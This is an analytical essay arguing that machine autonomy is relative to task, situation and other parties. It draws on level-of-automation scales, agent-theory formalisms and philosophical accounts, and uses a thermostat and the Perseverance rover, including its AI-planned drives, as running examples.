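# Machine autonomy as relative to task and situation

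## What people mean when they call a machine autonomous

People call a machine autonomous when it does some piece of work without a person steering it from moment to moment. The word has spread from robotics to cars, weapons and, lately, AI systems that operate software for a user, and the people who study these machines disagree about what it describes. Some treat autonomy as a property of the machine itself, like its weight. Many researchers in robotics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) think a machine is autonomous only for some task, under some conditions, and often with respect to some other party, such as its operator. On this view, which this report calls the relativity thesis, a statement about a machine's autonomy is incomplete without the task and the situation. In a 2013 article, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues counted the opposite belief among the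 "seven deadly myths" of autonomous systems.

NASA's Perseverance rover, which has been crossing Jezero Crater on Mars since 2021, is both self-driving and directed by people. JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Is Breaking Records* (2022), a news release from the laboratory that runs the rover, calls it self-driving in the headline and describes drivers on Earth who put on 3D glasses and plan the route stop by stop. People choose the stops, and between them the rover's navigation software, AutoNav, maps the ground ahead in three dimensions, identifies hazards and plans a way around them without further direction from Earth.

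How much this leaves to the rover depends on the terrain. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* describes its drive through a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. The straight-line route, including two stops at boulders that scientists wanted to inspect, was 520 metres. The rover drove 759 metres, and much of the difference came from AutoNav steering around rocks too small for the planners to see in orbital images. The rover found its own way between boulders, but scientists decided which ones it would visit, so whether Perseverance "is autonomous" depends on which of these tasks is meant.

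### The senses of the word

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for self and law, and the political sense is still the most familiar. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler mentions several other uses of the word, for regions that seek constitutional independence, patients who make informed and uncoerced choices about their treatment, and the ideal of an authentic life free from manipulation. In yet another sense, a nurse might say that an old man who still lives by himself has kept his autonomy.

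"Autonomous" can refer to permission or to ability. A region is autonomous because nobody outside it may overrule it, even if it governs badly. An old man is autonomous because he can cook, wash and get up the stairs. People talking about machines easily slip from one meaning to the other. Both uses also have limits that speakers seldom state. An autonomous region, for example, commonly runs its own schools but leaves the army to the state.

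Wheeler argues that the idea that matters for machines is control, and he points to the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. He then separates two kinds of autonomous AI. The demanding kind would generate its own goals and interests, and it figures in fears of a superintelligence at odds with humanity. The milder kind, which includes self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, requires only that people cede a significant degree of control to the system in its domain of operation. Most of the engineering dispute concerns the milder kind, whose definition already includes the restriction to a domain.

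### Automation and autonomy

Engineers have tried to define autonomy more precisely by contrasting it with automation. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, describes the usual contrast with kitchen and laundry machines. An automated machine follows a fixed pattern whether or not it has the desired effect. A toaster, for example, heats every kind of bread for the same time and burns some of it. An autonomous machine senses changes around it and responds to them, as a toaster would if it sensed how brown the bread was. A clothes dryer with a moisture sensor counts as autonomous until its owner sets it to a fixed heat, so the same appliance can be autonomous or automated depending on its setting. An aircraft's autopilot holds its glide path but disengages when it can no longer guarantee that path, for instance in bad weather.

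Among the definitions of autonomy that Goodrich and colleagues review, one allows an autonomous robot to follow orders as long as they leave the exact steps open. A second requires that no other agent intervene in decisions about how to pursue the goal, so a helpful instruction from the operator reduces the machine's autonomy. By contrast, a third, from the computer scientist Henry Hexmoor, treats autonomy as "a social notion" and considers a device autonomous when it faithfully carries a person's preferences and acts on them.

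Some definitions of automation leave little room for a contrast with autonomy. The US aviation regulator's design standard, FAA's *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human formerly carried out. The definition does not require the device to follow a fixed pattern. AutoNav would count as automation, because drivers on Earth once steered rovers around rocks, and the toaster that senses browning would count too.

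The thermostat is the standard embarrassment for anyone who wants a clean line. It senses its surroundings, acts on them and needs nobody's help, yet few would put it in the same class as a Mars rover. Goodrich and colleagues deal with it by separating two quantities. A machine's *behaviour potential* is the set of all the courses of events that its program can bring about within a time limit, and its *success potential* is the subset of these that reach the goal. Dividing the size of the second by the size of the first gives what they call *fulfilment*, a measure of how far the machine can do without help:

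fulfilment = |success potential| / |behaviour potential|

A thermostat might have the task of bringing a room to a chosen temperature or below within twenty minutes, using a sufficiently powerful air conditioner. It succeeds from every starting temperature in the range considered, so its fulfilment is one, the highest possible value. Its behaviour potential is tiny because it can only switch the cooling on and off. The thermostat is autonomous in the sense that it needs no one, but it can do almost nothing. Much of the disagreement over automation and autonomy seems to be about whether "autonomous" should describe a machine's independence or the range of things it can do, and people have never settled on one usage.

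### Levels

Another approach ranks machines by level instead of sorting them into autonomous and non-autonomous. Engineers had long divided work between people and machines using a list of what each did better, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, for example, while people were better at perceiving patterns and exercising judgment. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Thomas Sheridan recalls that in the 1970s people still commonly thought of a system as either automated or not, and that he and William Verplank proposed levels to counter this view.

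The proposal appeared in a report on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, including "semiautonomous" systems that a person supervises without working every joint. Their ten levels of automation run from full human control to full computer control. Such an ordered list is a level scale, and nearly every later scale, including those for driving and for AI agents, has the same general shape. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, an article for pilots and air traffic controllers, gives a compact version with nine steps:

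1. The person does everything, with no help.
2. The computer offers many ways of doing the task.
3. The computer ranks the ways.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation once the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer picks a method, acts, and always reports to the person.
8. The computer picks a method, acts, and reports only on request.
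9. The computer picks a method, acts, and takes no account of the person.

The top level of the 1978 list went a little further, and left it to the computer whether to do the job at all.

On an ordinary drive, AutoNav picks a path, follows it and sends the record home, which places it at step seven of Sheridan's levels. A thermostat that turns on the cooling and shows this on a screen is also at step seven. The rating correctly records that both machines choose the method without prior approval and that somebody hears about it afterwards. It does not describe what the job was, how hard it was, where else the machine could have done it or how often it would have failed. Goodrich and colleagues point out that Sheridan's levels take the machine's capability for granted and describe who is responsible for starting, stopping or interrupting the work. This is not a flaw, because the scale was built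 to describe that division of responsibility. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, to which *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the original report was never meant to give any.

The best-known revision, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), aimed to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision) and gives each stage its own level of automation. In an ordinary rover drive, for example, spacecraft cameras gather most of the information, people in 3D glasses do much of the analysis and choose the stops, and the rover does the driving. Automation is high at the first and last stages and low in the middle, so a single level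 for the whole process would misdescribe at least two of the four stages.

Levels can also shift during a job without anyone noticing. Sheridan quotes the accident report on Asiana flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot wanted to descend faster but selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft begin to climb, because it was below the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The aircraft lost height and then speed, and it struck the seawall short of the runway. Even from an accurate rating of the aircraft's automation, the crew could not have learned that they now had to control the airspeed themselves.

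Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, has a more basic objection to the ladder, which is that a scale from human control to computer control implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, and wants designers to aim for high levels of both. The rover suggests that this is possible, since AutoNav took over the steering while the scientists still had a say in the destination.

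### Task, function, situation, agent, harness

In this report, a *task* is a piece of work with a goal and a standard of success, such as reaching a given boulder with the wheels intact. A *function* is one of the operations that make up a task, such as detecting a rock, selecting a path, or turning the wheels. The *situation* is every condition that affects the work, including the surroundings, the tools, the time available, the other people and machines involved, and what is at stake. For a Mars rover, the situation includes a radio signal that takes about twenty minutes to arrive from Earth, so nobody could steer it by joystick.

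Goodrich and colleagues combine task and situation in a formal object they call a task environment. It consists of the possible states of the world, the allowed starting states, the states that count as success, a rule for how one state leads to another, and a time limit. The thermostat's perfect score held only for one task environment. With a weak air conditioner, or a limit of two minutes instead of twenty, the same thermostat running the same program will fail on a hot day.

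The remaining two terms come from recent AI. A *general-purpose agent* is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to pursue whatever goal its user sets. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it those tools, a memory, and a loop in which it acts, checks the result and acts again. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude, the company's language model, wrote the commands for Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. According to the trade publication R&D World, the engineers used Claude through Claude Code, a harness that Anthropic built for programming. The agent analysed orbital images and elevation data and produced a chain of waypoints in the same command language that human drivers use. Nobody had built the agent specifically for Mars, and the same model in the same harness might also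 be used to repair a web shop.

JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) states that the AI created the route without input from human route planners. According to R&D World, however, engineers ran every route through a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before they sent anything to Mars. The rover then covered 456 metres over two drives. Space.com's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* describes a video of the second drive in which the rover weighs alternative paths of its own. On Sheridan's nine steps, Claude's planning sits at about step five, because people had to approve the plan before it went ahead, while the rover's navigation stays at seven.

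### Why the rating matters

The choice of words matters because people act on it. A buyer who reads that a product is "fully autonomous" may plan to do without an operator. An insurer has to know who was in charge when something broke. Regulators write levels of automation into their documents. The FAA standard includes a table of them in a chapter of requirements for automated systems, and the levels used for driving bear on whether the person in the front seat must watch the road. Sheridan points out that it is often unclear how far pilots and controllers are responsible when things go wrong, because the cause may be an unusual traffic situation or a slight misunderstanding of what the automation was doing. He asks developers for clear guidelines on who holds authority.

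Sheridan observes that users sometimes expect automation to have more information than it does, and that this causes them trouble mostly in unusual conditions. Users can easily make this mistake when they take the rating an engineer obtained for a machine on one task, in good conditions, and apply it to another task.

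## The argument that no system is autonomous in general

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues reject seven beliefs that they think mislead designers and buyers of machines. The fourth is that autonomous systems are autonomous, and they argue that the term is, strictly speaking, a misnomer. They lead up to this claim by rejecting the beliefs that autonomy is a single thing, that a scale of levels is a scientific basis for planning a machine's development, and that autonomy is a "widget", a component that an engineer can add to a machine. Against the first of these, they distinguish the capacity to do without help from freedom from outside control.

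Their argument starts from the claim that no person or machine can perform competently in every task and situation. They offer little support for this, but it doesn't need much.

At the other extreme, even the simplest machine can look autonomous if its task is narrow enough. A home thermostat keeps a house warm for years without anyone operating it, and Bradshaw and colleagues credit it with admirable capacity and freedom for that one job, at least until it drifts out of calibration. But its makers did not design it to work outdoors in Antarctica, where temperatures fall far below those in a living room. It would no longer do its job there, even though its parts and program were the same.

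The human example is a Navy SEAL, a member of the US Navy's special operations force. A SEAL on a mission relies on his teammates for work that no single person can do, and the team relies on the wider mission and on other units nearby, even though people usually think of him as highly autonomous. The thermostat fails because conditions changed, whereas the SEAL depends on other people even while he does his job very well.

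Bradshaw and colleagues do not spell out how these observations lead to their conclusion that autonomy is relative to task and situation, but they seem to reason that "autonomous" is informative only when the speaker says which task and which situation it applies to. If the word means able to do every task in every situation without help, it describes nothing. If it means able to do some task in some situation without help, it describes nearly every device, including thermostats.

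Bradshaw and colleagues call it "dangerously misguided" to speak of autonomy without describing how the task fits into its situation, because a program may perform very well without supervision in the circumstances its designer had in mind and then fail badly when the context shifts. People in authority who think of the program as simply autonomous have no reason to ask where its competence ends.

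### The Pentagon's advisers

The Defense Science Board's report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) prompted the article. The Board is a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. The armed services had spent a good deal of time and money defining autonomy and drawing up levels of it, and the Board's task force recommended that they stop.

Much of the Board's complaint concerns planners who had treated Sheridan's descriptive levels as successive milestones, as if a vehicle worked at one level for a whole mission and each level were harder to build than the last. In practice, a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and people may delegate one while keeping another. A drone might follow its waypoints unaided while analysts on the ground interpret its camera footage. It is then operating at two levels at once, and the division of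 work may change again when it lands.

The Board prefers to treat autonomy as a capability that helps people and machines accomplish a mission together. The capability's usefulness depends on the mission, the surroundings, the users and the vehicle, and "there is no value without context". For its own purposes, the Board calls a capability autonomous once people have delegated it to the machine, so the word applies to planning a path or landing, not to the aircraft as a whole. It wants commanders to understand that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, and that people supervise every system to some degree.

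The Board also draws on the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon for a reason to expect every system to have limits. What a program can do depends on its information, its computing time and the quality of its algorithms. The Board infers that designers fix a vehicle's independence in advance. This inference is weaker for a machine that keeps learning after delivery, but such a machine still has finite information and time.

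The Board still thought the services were underusing autonomous functions that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing, or returning to base when the radio link fails. It partly blamed the word "autonomy", which made some military leaders imagine computers taking uncontrolled action.

The Board also recommends that the services buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle, so that they can upgrade the software without building a new aircraft. Although this seems to treat autonomy as a component, it is compatible with the complaint about widgets if one distinguishes the software from what people can achieve with it. Engineers can move the software from one aircraft to another, but for each aircraft and mission they have to find out again what it can do.

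Bradshaw and colleagues go further than the Board. They regard autonomy as an "idealized characterization" of how the machine, the work and the situation interact, not as a kind of technology. They also add seven objections of their own to levels of autonomy, only one of which is that autonomy is relative to the context of activity. They also object that levels treat very different kinds of work as equivalent, that it is often unclear which of two actions belongs higher on the scale, and that a scale for dividing work between a person and a machine doesn't help with teamwork, in which each supports what the other is doing. These three objections would count against a level scale even if autonomy were not relative to task and situation.

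### Autonomous from whom, and for what

Researchers in agent theory, the branch of computer science that models programs and people as agents with goals, had reached a similar position earlier and stated it more precisely. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, claims that autonomy is relational. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, call it "relational and situated". On their account, an agent is either autonomous from other agents or its environment, or dependent on them, with respect to a resource it needs and a goal it pursues.

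In the lecture *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) distinguishes the ways in which autonomy is relative. X may be autonomous from Y but not from Z, and may be autonomous from Y only in some contexts or for some goals. A teenager with a bus pass is autonomous from her parents for getting to school, but not when the drivers are on strike, and not for paying the rent.

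This leaves out how well the agent has to do. For that one can borrow from Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, an article of 2022 that defines *power* and leaves autonomy itself for later research. They treat a task τ as a pair, an action α and a goal g. An agent Ag has power over the task when it has the abilities and resources to reach g through α, in a context c and at a time t. Since even a capable agent sometimes fails, they add a *degree of ability*, DoA, which is the probability of success, and require it to exceed a high threshold σ:

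Pow(Ag, τ, c, t) = true → DoA(Ag, τ, c, t) > σ

Below a second, lower threshold the agent lacks the power, and in between one cannot say. Dependence then combines one agent's lack of power (LoPow) with another agent's power. Agent i depends on agent j for a task when i cannot do it and j can:

ObjDep(i, j, τ, c, t) = LoPow(i, τ, c, t) ∧ Pow(j, τ, c, t)

It would be tempting to define autonomy as the absence of dependence, but that will not do. Suppose that neither the thermostat nor its owner can regulate the temperature outdoors in Antarctica. By this formula the thermostat does not depend on its owner for the task, because the owner lacks the power too. Yet it would be odd to call the thermostat autonomous at something it cannot do. A useful definition has to require success as well as the absence of help. Putting the pieces together gives a statement with five places:

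*M is autonomous from Y for task T, in conditions C, at success rate p* if M completes T in C without input from Y at least a fraction p of the time.

The table fills in the places for the thermostat and for the AI system that planned two of Perseverance's drives in December 2025.

| Place | Thermostat | AI-planned rover drive |
|---|---|---|
| Machine (M) | A thermostat with a sufficiently powerful air conditioner | The language model Claude in its programming harness |
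| Task (T) | Bring a room to a chosen temperature or below within twenty minutes | Write the waypoints for a drive that the rover can complete safely |
| Conditions (C) | An ordinary room, starting within the expected range of temperatures | Jezero Crater, with orbital images and elevation data of the ground |
| Other party (Y) | The people in the room, once one of them has chosen the temperature | Human route planners |
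| Success rate (p) | 1, in Goodrich and colleagues' idealised example | Unknown, since two drives are too few to estimate it |

Changing a single entry can make a true statement false. The statement about the rover drive is true if the other party is the human route planners, but false if it is the engineers who checked the routes. Someone who says only that an AI planned the drive "autonomously" doesn't specify which is meant. The missing success rate matters just as much. Two completed drives show that the system can do the task, but they give very little evidence of how often it would fail on harder ground.

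The same form applies to the SEAL. He needs every one of his teammates, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call AND-dependence. But working in a group need not reduce a person's autonomy overall, because, as Castelfranchi and Falcone point out, a group limits its members but can also give them powers and resources that increase their autonomy. With a medic beside him, the SEAL depends on the medic but depends less on a hospital two hundred miles away. Whether the team has made him more or less autonomous therefore depends on the other party in question, such as the medic or the hospital.

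### Four claims

Writers who say that autonomy is relative often run together four claims that differ a good deal in strength:

- Limited competence: no system performs competently in every task and situation.
- The relativity thesis: a statement about a machine's autonomy is incomplete until the task and the situation are named.
- The interaction claim: autonomy lies in the interaction between machine, work and situation, and not in the machine.
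- The no-ratings claim: a single rating, meaning one level or score for a whole system, is useless.

Limited competence does not by itself establish the relativity thesis. Nobody speaks every language, but "she is bilingual" is a complete statement. If "autonomous" meant "competent at everything", limited competence would make every statement that a machine is autonomous false rather than incomplete. The word "misnomer" suggests that Bradshaw and colleagues sometimes mean that such statements are false. To show that they are incomplete, Bradshaw and colleagues must rule out both "competent at every task" and "competent at some task" as meanings of "autonomous", along with meanings in between, such as "able to do most tasks of its kind in normal conditions without help". The argument succeeds only if speakers and listeners have no shared idea of which tasks and conditions are normal.

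The relativity thesis also does not depend on machines having limited competence. If somebody built a machine that succeeded at everything, one could say that it was autonomous for every task in every situation, and that statement would be complete and true. This is one reason very general AI systems are an interesting case for the thesis.

The relativity thesis does not by itself establish the interaction claim. A car's range on a full tank depends on its speed, its load and the hills, so a figure for range is incomplete without them, but the tank is still part of the car. The conclusion that autonomy is not in the machine needs a further premise, perhaps that people and machines mix their contributions so thoroughly that nobody can credit the machine with a share of its own. This is plausible for Perseverance on an ordinary drive, but much less so for a thermostat in an empty house.

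Goodrich and colleagues show that autonomy can be a property of the machine even if success is relative. They propose viewing an agent's autonomy as the set of algorithms it can carry out, given its body and its computer. That set stays the same when the machine is moved, while the machine's fulfilment changes with the task and the surroundings.

Conversely, the interaction claim implies the relativity thesis. If autonomy describes how a machine, a task and a situation interact, then a statement about the machine alone leaves out the task and the situation.

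The no-ratings claim does not follow from any of the others. Fuel economy depends on how and where people drive, yet a figure from a standard test helps them choose between cars. A rating of autonomy would be useless if there were no agreed set of tasks to test, or if success on those tasks were a poor guide to success on others. Both may be true of many machines, but showing this needs evidence beyond the fact that autonomy is relative. Whether a rating is useful also depends on its purpose. The Board found levels unhelpful for designing systems, and Bradshaw and colleagues deny that levels are a scientific basis for a development plan. A rating that served neither purpose could still help an insurer sort claims.

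### Solubility and strength

A critic can ask why autonomy should differ from the many ordinary properties that depend on conditions but still belong to the thing itself. Sugar dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, and more of it dissolves in hot water than in cold. A steel beam loses strength in a fire. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. They concern how a thing would behave under certain conditions, and the thing has them even when those conditions are absent, as sugar is soluble even when it is dry in a jar.

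It seems best to concede the point about the capacity to do a task. "This machine would complete the task in these conditions without help" has the same form as "this lump would dissolve in water". The concession weakens the interaction claim but is consistent with the relativity thesis, because solubility also depends on the solvent and the temperature, which a chemist has to name when they matter.

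People usually call a substance "soluble" without naming the solvent, because the word is taken to mean soluble in water at about room temperature. Falcone and Castelfranchi make the same allowance for agents. They note that different weather or a different force of gravity could change what an agent's actions achieve, and then assume standard conditions, meaning the usual situation in which the agent operates. A home thermostat has standard conditions because everybody knows what a home is like, so one can say that it works by itself without specifying the conditions.

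So the relativity thesis has the most force where no such default exists. Bradshaw and colleagues observed in 2013 that most machines had tasks that were fixed as well as predefined. For those machines, a default is often easy to supply. A general-purpose agent has no fixed task, so a listener can infer very little from "what it normally does".

The comparison with solubility has another problem, which is that a machine's autonomy is relative to another party. Sugar stays soluble no matter how closely someone watches it, but a machine stops acting autonomously from its operator as soon as the operator takes the controls, even if nothing inside the machine has changed. The critic can answer that some dispositions also depend on outside conditions, the stock example being a key that loses its power to open the front door when the householder changes the lock. That is a fair answer, but it gives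 up most of the objection's appeal. If autonomy is more like the key's power than like solubility, an engineer has to examine the people around a machine, as well as the machine itself, to tell whether it is autonomous from anyone.

### Adults

People call adults autonomous without naming a task. A doctor who respects a patient's autonomy does not begin by listing what the patient can do. If people can be called autonomous in this general sense, perhaps machines can too.

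The reply in Bradshaw and colleagues, and in the Defense Science Board's report, is that people are not fully autonomous either. This is true, but it misses what the doctor means. She is not claiming that her patient is competent at everything. She means that the decision about the operation is the patient's to make, and a patient who cannot cook, drive or read a scan has as much right to it as a surgeon would. "Autonomous" here describes a standing that other people recognise. (Some theorists locate autonomy in the ability to set one's own goals, for people and machines alike, which is a different account again.)

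A better reply is that this standing is also relative to another party and a domain, and everyone knows what they are. The other party is the rest of society, and the domain is the person's own life. An adult may refuse an operation, for example, but may not perform one on a neighbour. When this default is in doubt, people name the task again. Under English law, a person has or lacks mental capacity for a particular decision at the time they have to make it. A woman with dementia may be able to decide what to eat and with whom to spend the afternoon, but not whether to sell her house.

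The old man is said to have kept his autonomy because he still manages by himself. Here the word does describe capacity, and again nobody lists the tasks. Listeners can do without a list because they know roughly what living alone involves, and because certain human abilities usually occur together. A man who shops, cooks and pays his bills can probably also answer the door and call a plumber. Machine abilities need not occur in the same combinations. The software that steers a rover around boulders on Mars cannot read a traffic light, and an observer could not learn this by watching the rover cross a crater.

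This seems to be the best answer to the objection, but it makes the relativity thesis depend partly on facts about machines. The more reliably success at one task predicted success at others, the less a speaker would lose by not naming the task.

### Müller's milder view

In *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments*, the philosopher Müller (2012) accepts that autonomy is relative but does not conclude that the word is a misnomer. He defines one agent as autonomous from another to the extent that it pursues its goals without the other's input. He adds that one often has to specify the kind of input or ability. For example, a delivery robot might be autonomous from its user in finding its way around a hospital, but not in deciding what to deliver.

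Müller's definition differs from the accounts above in two ways. First, it treats autonomy as independence from other agents only, whereas Castelfranchi also includes independence from the environment. For Müller, an animal that can live only in one particular cave is no less autonomous for that. Second, his definition does not mention success, so the thermostat in Antarctica is as autonomous from its owner as it ever was, even though it now works badly. Müller thus separates whether anybody is helping from whether the work gets done, two questions that Bradshaw and colleagues tend to merge. A drawback is that a broken machine which nobody bothers to correct counts as highly autonomous. Anyone deciding whether to leave a machine alone will therefore want to know its success rate too.

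On this view autonomy comes in degrees, so Müller can say that robots need more of it. That would be hard to say if nothing counted as autonomous. His example is the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. He writes that no robot of the time could cope with the inside of the reactor unless somebody could specify the conditions there beforehand. A robot for that job has to rely less on its makers' foresight and its users' instructions. Müller accepts that users would have less control over such a robot, but expects them to gain more from being able to interact with it as they do with other agents.

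He pictures the possibilities as a space with two axes, the complexity of the task and the complexity of the environment. Classical industrial robots do complex tasks in simple, controlled environments, while animals mostly do simpler tasks in uncontrolled ones. It is easy to compare a robot with its predecessor if the new one handles harder tasks in more complex environments, because it has advanced on both axes. But a welding robot is ahead of an insect in task complexity and behind it in environmental complexity, so ranking them on a single scale would require deciding how much weight to give each axis.

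## Accounts that place autonomy in the machine itself

Müller's definition concerns how an agent pursues its goals and leaves open where those goals came from. Other writers think the origin matters most. They look for autonomy inside the machine, in how it produces its goals, controls its behaviour or keeps itself in existence. Whether a machine does any of these things doesn't obviously depend on its current task.

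### Goals of its own

In *Autonomy: Variable and Generative* (2002), Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe define autonomy as the ability to generate one's own goals. An agent with this ability can also choose between competing goals, and can adopt somebody else's goal when that serves its own ends. They were unhappy that other researchers called a program autonomous whenever its behaviour looked flexible, without identifying anything inside the program that made it so.

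On their account, goals come from *motivations*, which are standing preferences such as curiosity or hunger. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank. They write a motivation as a triple ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is its kind, v is its current strength and b records whether that strength is fixed. A warehouse robot's "hunger" might grow as its battery drains. Once the strength passes a threshold, the robot "generates" a goal simply by retrieving, from its store of known goals, the one that would reduce the hunger most, perhaps reaching the charger.

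The definition belongs to a hierarchy in which each class is a subset of the one before:

- An *object* is anything with at least one capability.
- An *agent* is an object with at least one goal, which may be a goal that someone else ascribes to it.
- An *autonomous agent* is an agent with at least one motivation.

For Luck and colleagues, a knife is an object that becomes an agent while someone cuts a steak with it. A robot that rivets panels onto an aircraft is also an agent, and they would call it autonomous if it had motivations such as hunger and achievement. They need the category of autonomous agents to stop a regress. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never begin, so some agents must produce their own goals. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that any machine is autonomous, because the agent at the start of the chain could always be a person.

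Luck and colleagues call autonomy in this sense absolute, because an agent either can generate its own goals or cannot. They set aside the possibility that goal generation comes in degrees. Needing help does not make an agent less autonomous. In one of their examples, Michael cannot finish a paper alone and has to persuade Steve to adopt his goal. Michael remains as autonomous as he was before, and so does Steve, who may refuse.

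By this definition, a thermostat is an agent but not an autonomous one, because the householder chooses the temperature. The same is true of Perseverance on an ordinary drive, because people choose its stops. A language-model agent that sets its own subgoals is a stronger candidate. If a user tells it to repair a web shop, it may decide to reproduce the fault, read the logs and test a fix, steps the user may not have thought of. But it derives them all from the user's goal, whereas motivations, for Luck and colleagues, are not derived from anything further. One test is whether the agent would still have a goal without the request, and an agent that just waits for its next instruction would not.

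An agent that refuses some requests is a harder case, because Luck and colleagues treat choosing whether to cooperate as a mark of autonomous agents. If a filter in the harness blocks the request, the refusal isn't the agent's own. If the refusal comes from preferences the model acquired in training, those preferences might count as motivations, since Luck and colleagues allow motivations to be innate.

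That allowance makes their definition easier to satisfy than they probably intended. Suppose a factory builds a thermostat with a fixed target temperature and a variable called "cold", whose strength is the gap between the target and the room temperature. When the gap is large enough, the thermostat retrieves the goal of warming the room. Nothing in the triple rules this out, so the thermostat would be an autonomous agent under their definition. To exclude it, Luck and colleagues would have to say more about what makes a number in a program a motivation.

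### Boden's three dimensions

The cognitive scientist Boden (1993) had earlier argued in *Autonomy and Artificiality* that autonomy comes in degrees. Her account was meant to reconcile two opposing intuitions. One is that a creature is less autonomous if its surroundings determine what it does, like the ant in Herbert Simon's example, whose winding path is a series of simple reactions to the ground. The other, held by many robot builders of the early 1990s, is that a robot following a plan written in advance by a programmer is a puppet. They preferred machines whose bodies suited their surroundings so well that they needed no such plan.

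Boden replies that autonomy is "not an all-or-nothing property" and picks out three aspects of how a creature controls its behaviour. They could be called indirectness, self-generation and reflection:

- *Indirectness* is the extent to which inner mechanisms, which depend partly on the creature's own history, come between its surroundings and its response.
- *Self-generation* is the extent to which the creature itself produced these mechanisms, as opposed to having them imposed from outside.
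- *Reflection* is the extent to which the creature can reflect on the mechanisms, or selectively modify them, in the light of its general interests or the problem at hand.

Self-generation is the least familiar of these. Boden illustrates it with Boids, a computer simulation of flocking in which each bird keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches its neighbours' average speed and direction, and moves towards the middle of the group. The flock splits around an obstacle and rejoins on the far side, although no rule mentions a flock. In other research, simulated evolution shaped the neural networks of insect-like robots. If a robot's task required only eyes, the network could lose its links to the whiskers and the spare units could become part of the visual system, though nobody had planned this.

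Neither example helps with reflection. Boden thought the best models of it were still the older AI programs that planned at several levels. Wheeler treats the three dimensions as the axes of an "autonomy space", and we might place our three machines in it roughly as follows.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Planetary rover | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirectness | Very low, since the current temperature settles the response | Moderate, since the rover steers by a map it makes as it drives | High during a task, since earlier results change what it does next, but it may keep nothing afterwards |
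| Self-generation | None | Low, since engineers wrote the navigation software | Mixed, since nobody wrote the model's rules by hand, but its developers chose the training and its user chose the goal |
| Reflection | None | Low, since it can replace a path but not its way of choosing paths | Partial, since it can criticise and rewrite its plan, but usually not the model that wrote the plan |

The language-model agent is ahead of the rover on every axis, but that doesn't show which would cross a crater more safely. A system can also be high on one axis and low on another, as with a flock, which shows a great deal of self-generation but no reflection. Boden gives no rule for ranking two systems when each is ahead on a different axis.

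Wheeler also thinks the three dimensions are incomplete, because a fully autonomous agent must be able to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. An agent's to-do list for one repair job falls far short of that. *Autonomy, ethical*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines autonomy as the capacity to assess one's basic desires and values critically, revise them if there is reason to, and act on those one endorses. Boden's reflection falls short of this definition in the same way, since an agent that rewrites its plan for the web shop has reconsidered how to repair the shop but not whether it is worth repairing.

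### Systems that produce themselves

Some biologists have a more basic objection to all these machines, that somebody else made them and keeps them going. *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) sorts the definitions of autonomy current in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike systems in software, robots and chemistry. *Behavioural autonomy* is a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with the surroundings, and a system can have it even if a designer decided what the system is. *Constitutive autonomy* belongs only to systems that constitute their own identity.

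The model for constitutive autonomy is the living cell, whose chemical reactions build a membrane that holds the reactions together. Biologists call this *autopoiesis*, or self-production. Froese and colleagues define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, where the components continuously regenerate the network and make the system a distinguishable unity in the domain where they exist.

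The biologist Francisco Varela wanted a wider notion than autopoiesis, one that could cover systems without a metabolism, such as social ones. In 1979 he defined an autonomous system as a network of processes that recursively depend on each other for their own generation and realisation, and that together form a recognisable unity. This is nearly the same as the definition of autopoiesis, except that the processes don't have to make or destroy anything physical.

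A thermostat passes many behavioural tests for autonomy. Stan Franklin, whom Froese and colleagues discuss, counts thermostats, people and a remotely controlled Mars explorer as autonomous agents. Froese and colleagues complain that machines meet such criteria so easily that the word "autonomous" may become meaningless.

Neither the thermostat nor the rover is autonomous under the constitutive definition. In 1974, Varela and two colleagues called such machines "by constitution non-autonomous" because their existence as units does not depend on their operation. A thermostat on a shop shelf is still a thermostat, whereas a cell that stops working falls apart. The rover also cannot regrow a worn wheel.

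A language-model agent fails too, at least on the original definition. The model is a file that stays the same whether or not anyone runs it. The agent comes a little closer to meeting Varela's wider definition, because its notes lead to subgoals, which lead to further notes. But the harness, which people wrote, starts and stops this loop. Some researchers also argue that no computation could be autopoietic even in principle, though others dispute this.

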